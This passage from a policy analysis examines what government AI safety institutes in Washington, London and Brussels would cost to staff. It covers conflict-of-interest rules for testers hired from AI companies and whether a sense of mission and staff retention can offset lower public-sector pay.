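The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated what the American centre would need to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A "limited" centre, costing $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations. An "equipped" one, costing $84 million, could test models more often, work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI, and help set up a centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks.

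IFP charges every employee at $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, which it raises to about $350,000 to cover benefits and other costs. It then adds 10% for overheads, and 18% on top of that for contractors and computing. The equipped budget therefore implies a staff of about:

$84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18 × $350,000) ≈ 185

By the same method, the limited centre would have about 57. Computing gets 8% of the budget, which is about $5.7 million a year at the equipped centre. METR and Redwood used $400,000 worth of computing in their brief investigation at OpenAI, so $5.7 million would pay for about 14 investigations of that size, with nothing left for other computing.

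IFP admits that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, whom it wants to pay above the normal limit through special authorities for scientific posts. The estimate also assumes, less plausibly, that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. UK AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and a model solved it on the day of its first use, so the centre would probably have to keep most of its test builders.

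IFP wants Congress to close the gap by appropriating more money and creating a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and other projects. Fellowships would suit people who want to spend a year or two in government. But if AI developers could contribute, they might end up paying the people who test their models. The foundation would need a rule against that, or at least a common fund that gave donors no say over who was hired.

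### Conflicts of interest

People from AI companies know how developers train models and when a test is likely to give misleading results. Geoffrey Irving, for example, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist, and Simon Möller moved from Google to the EU AI Office.

Critics worry that experts hired from AI companies will favour their old employers, or future ones. Their background can also influence them more subtly. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". A tester with the same blinders might overlook a danger that the developers had overlooked, even if she owned no shares. Working outside a company changed Irving's mind, which suggests mixing former laboratory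 staff with academics and security specialists.

The opposite danger is that a government distrusts people because of where they used to work, as the Trump administration apparently did with Collin Burns. Applying the same rules to everyone is a better safeguard than relying on a president's opinion of one company.

The American rules are the most detailed. NIST's testers must disclose their finances confidentially within 30 days of starting and then every year. Federal criminal law bars employees from official work that would affect their own financial interests, so a tester with shares in a developer must normally sell them or not work on its models. Ethics rules also generally keep a new employee off specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. This protects against favouritism, but it can prevent the person who knows a developer's systems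 best from working on them.

Officials also face restrictions after they leave government. Former American officials may never represent a new employer to the government on a specific matter they handled, though they may work for an AI company. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take outside jobs, and the government can impose a waiting period. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid those that conflict with its interests.

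Long bans on returning to industry would make recruitment harder for bodies that hire people for a few years at a time, since engineers would be less likely to join if they could not go back to their profession. Requiring recruits to sell shares and to avoid work on a former employer's models for a while addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest with less harm to recruitment.

### Can a sense of mission make up for lower pay?

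Some people accept much less money for this work. Xander Davies, who helps lead UK AISI's misuse red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Star. Irving explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he took his first government job because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. But the mission must have been enough for the people who joined, and nobody has interviewed the engineers who turned the institute down.

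Retention would be a better test, but there is little public evidence on it. The institute's technical staff grew from about 90 to more than 100 in ten months, so it recruited people faster than it lost them. Some senior figures left fairly soon. Irving left about two years after he started, and Yarin Gal, a research director, has also left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left in 2024 after two years in the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The institute has also changed its head twice. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge.

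Irving's departure is poor evidence that pay drives people out. He left for family reasons, to start a nonprofit, and stayed on as an adviser. The moves from Brussels to London by at least two people in 2025 are better evidence, although the reasons for them are not public. Both bodies offer the chance to make AI safer, so mission alone does not explain the moves. London paid more and had fewer bureaucratic constraints.

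Short stays also have a cost that headcounts hide:

*replacements needed each year* = *number of staff* ÷ *average stay in years*

An institute with 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average must hire 50 people a year to keep its size. If they stay for four years, it needs to hire 25. If higher pay kept people for an extra year or two, lower recruitment and training costs could therefore offset part of the expense. Brussels has the most to gain from raising pay, since it pays the least and can hire only EU citizens. A raise would help less in Washington as long as new recruits can lose their jobs by default after a year.
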